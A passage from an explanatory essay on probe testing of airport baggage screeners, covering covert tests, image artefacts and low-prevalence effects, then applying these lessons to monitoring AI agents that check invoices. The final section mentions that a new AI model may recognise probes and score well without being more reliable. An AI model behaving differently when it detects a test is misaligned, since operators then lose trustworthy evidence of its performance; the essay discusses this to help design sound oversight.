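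But nobody matched the covert tests to the probes for difficulty, so the comparison of levels lacks an important control. The odds of passing a covert test were a third as high at the second difficulty level as at the first, and about an eighth as high at the third. The 79% therefore depends heavily on how hard the airport made its tests. The quality-control team also reassessed each test's difficulty after the result was known, which may have influenced the ratings.

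Covert tests can also go wrong if screeners recognise the testers. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a suspected case. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers in the United States, had local staff run covert tests at airports. When it hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed covert, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

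### Pictures that look wrong

Screeners can sometimes tell that a weapon is a projection. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 probe images from one airport. After correcting for the extra missed probes they had included, they found that 24% of the images had visible artefacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything else. In 26%, the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A third of the images had at least one of these problems.

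The problems were more common when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than when it projected one into a bag (8%). The airport could therefore make its probes more realistic by putting more of them in bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against dropping tray probes altogether, because screeners might then pay less attention to trays.

An artefact biases the hit rate only if it helps screeners find the threat. In the follow-up study *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%, a factor of about 1.1. That bias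 would explain only a small part of a twofold gap between probes and real objects. Implausible hiding places may matter more, but the model did not estimate their effect separately.

### Probes that change how people search

People tend to overlook targets that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Airports use probes partly to counter this effect, so the probes may improve the performance they measure.

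Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested probes on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the real trials contained a T. Adding 50 probes to 250 real trials helped the students find more of the real Ts without causing more false alarms.

In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more its detection improved, and detection of a letter that never appeared in them did not improve. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared most often in the probes, which may explain this pattern. In a fourth, the probes helped even when students got no feedback, so Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to a change in how common the target seemed.

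If screeners respond in the same way, probes with guns make them better at finding guns, both projected and real, but not necessarily at finding items missing from the library. The hit rate on probes would then overstate how well they find such items. However, weapons may share some features, whereas Ts and Os share almost none. Becker and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with guns and knives, probes helped even though the guns and knives in the probes differed from those in the real trials.

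Probes can also make people more willing to report a target. Chen and Howe had students search noisy images for fuzzy ovals that stood for tumours, and compared two procedures with the same workload. In one, two students read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one student read each image, and the time saved was used for catch trials, extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Students found more of the real targets with the second procedure, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and the students were no better at telling targets from background. The evidence for the extra false alarms was much stronger than for the extra hits.

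The catch trials may not have caused all of those false alarms, because the second procedure also had a more lenient rule for confirming a find. Chen and Howe still advised against a clinical trial. The result also gives airports reason for caution. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that two screeners with the same ability can have different hit rates because one flags bags more readily. The four-year study could not check for this because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which were rejected only for containing too much liquid.

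### What carries over to AI systems

The rare-target effect probably doesn't apply to an invoice agent that starts each task with an empty context and whose weights don't change. It carries nothing over from earlier invoices, so extra probes can't make it more likely to catch a duplicate. The effect could apply if the agent handles many invoices in one session, keeps a memory, or learns from its own logs. The airports' probe share of 1–4% is partly meant to keep screeners attentive, so it isn't a useful benchmark for AI.

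As with screeners, probes may show an operator which of two AI agents is better even when both fail more often on real work than on probes. But relying on this ranking is riskier with AI models, because a new model may be much better than the old one at recognising probes and could rank higher without being more reliable.

Operators can also run an independent check, the equivalent of a covert test, by asking a few real suppliers to bill twice for the same delivery without involving the team that writes the probes. This works best for common failures. Screeners missed about 250 of the 1,184 real items, which is plenty for a comparison. If an agent missed 1 duplicate in 10,000, the same number of tests would have an 89% chance of showing no failures.

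The American experience also shows that an operator has to check whether the probes are running. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports submitted no probe results. The Transportation Security Administration blamed software problems that had kept the probes switched off on new X-ray machines, and older machines that required staff to upload results by hand. The agency had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. GAO recommended that it ensure complete reporting, and has since closed the recommendation as implemented. An operator of AI agents can avoid this problem by comparing the number of probes graded with the number sent, and treating any missing ones as unknown rather than as passes.
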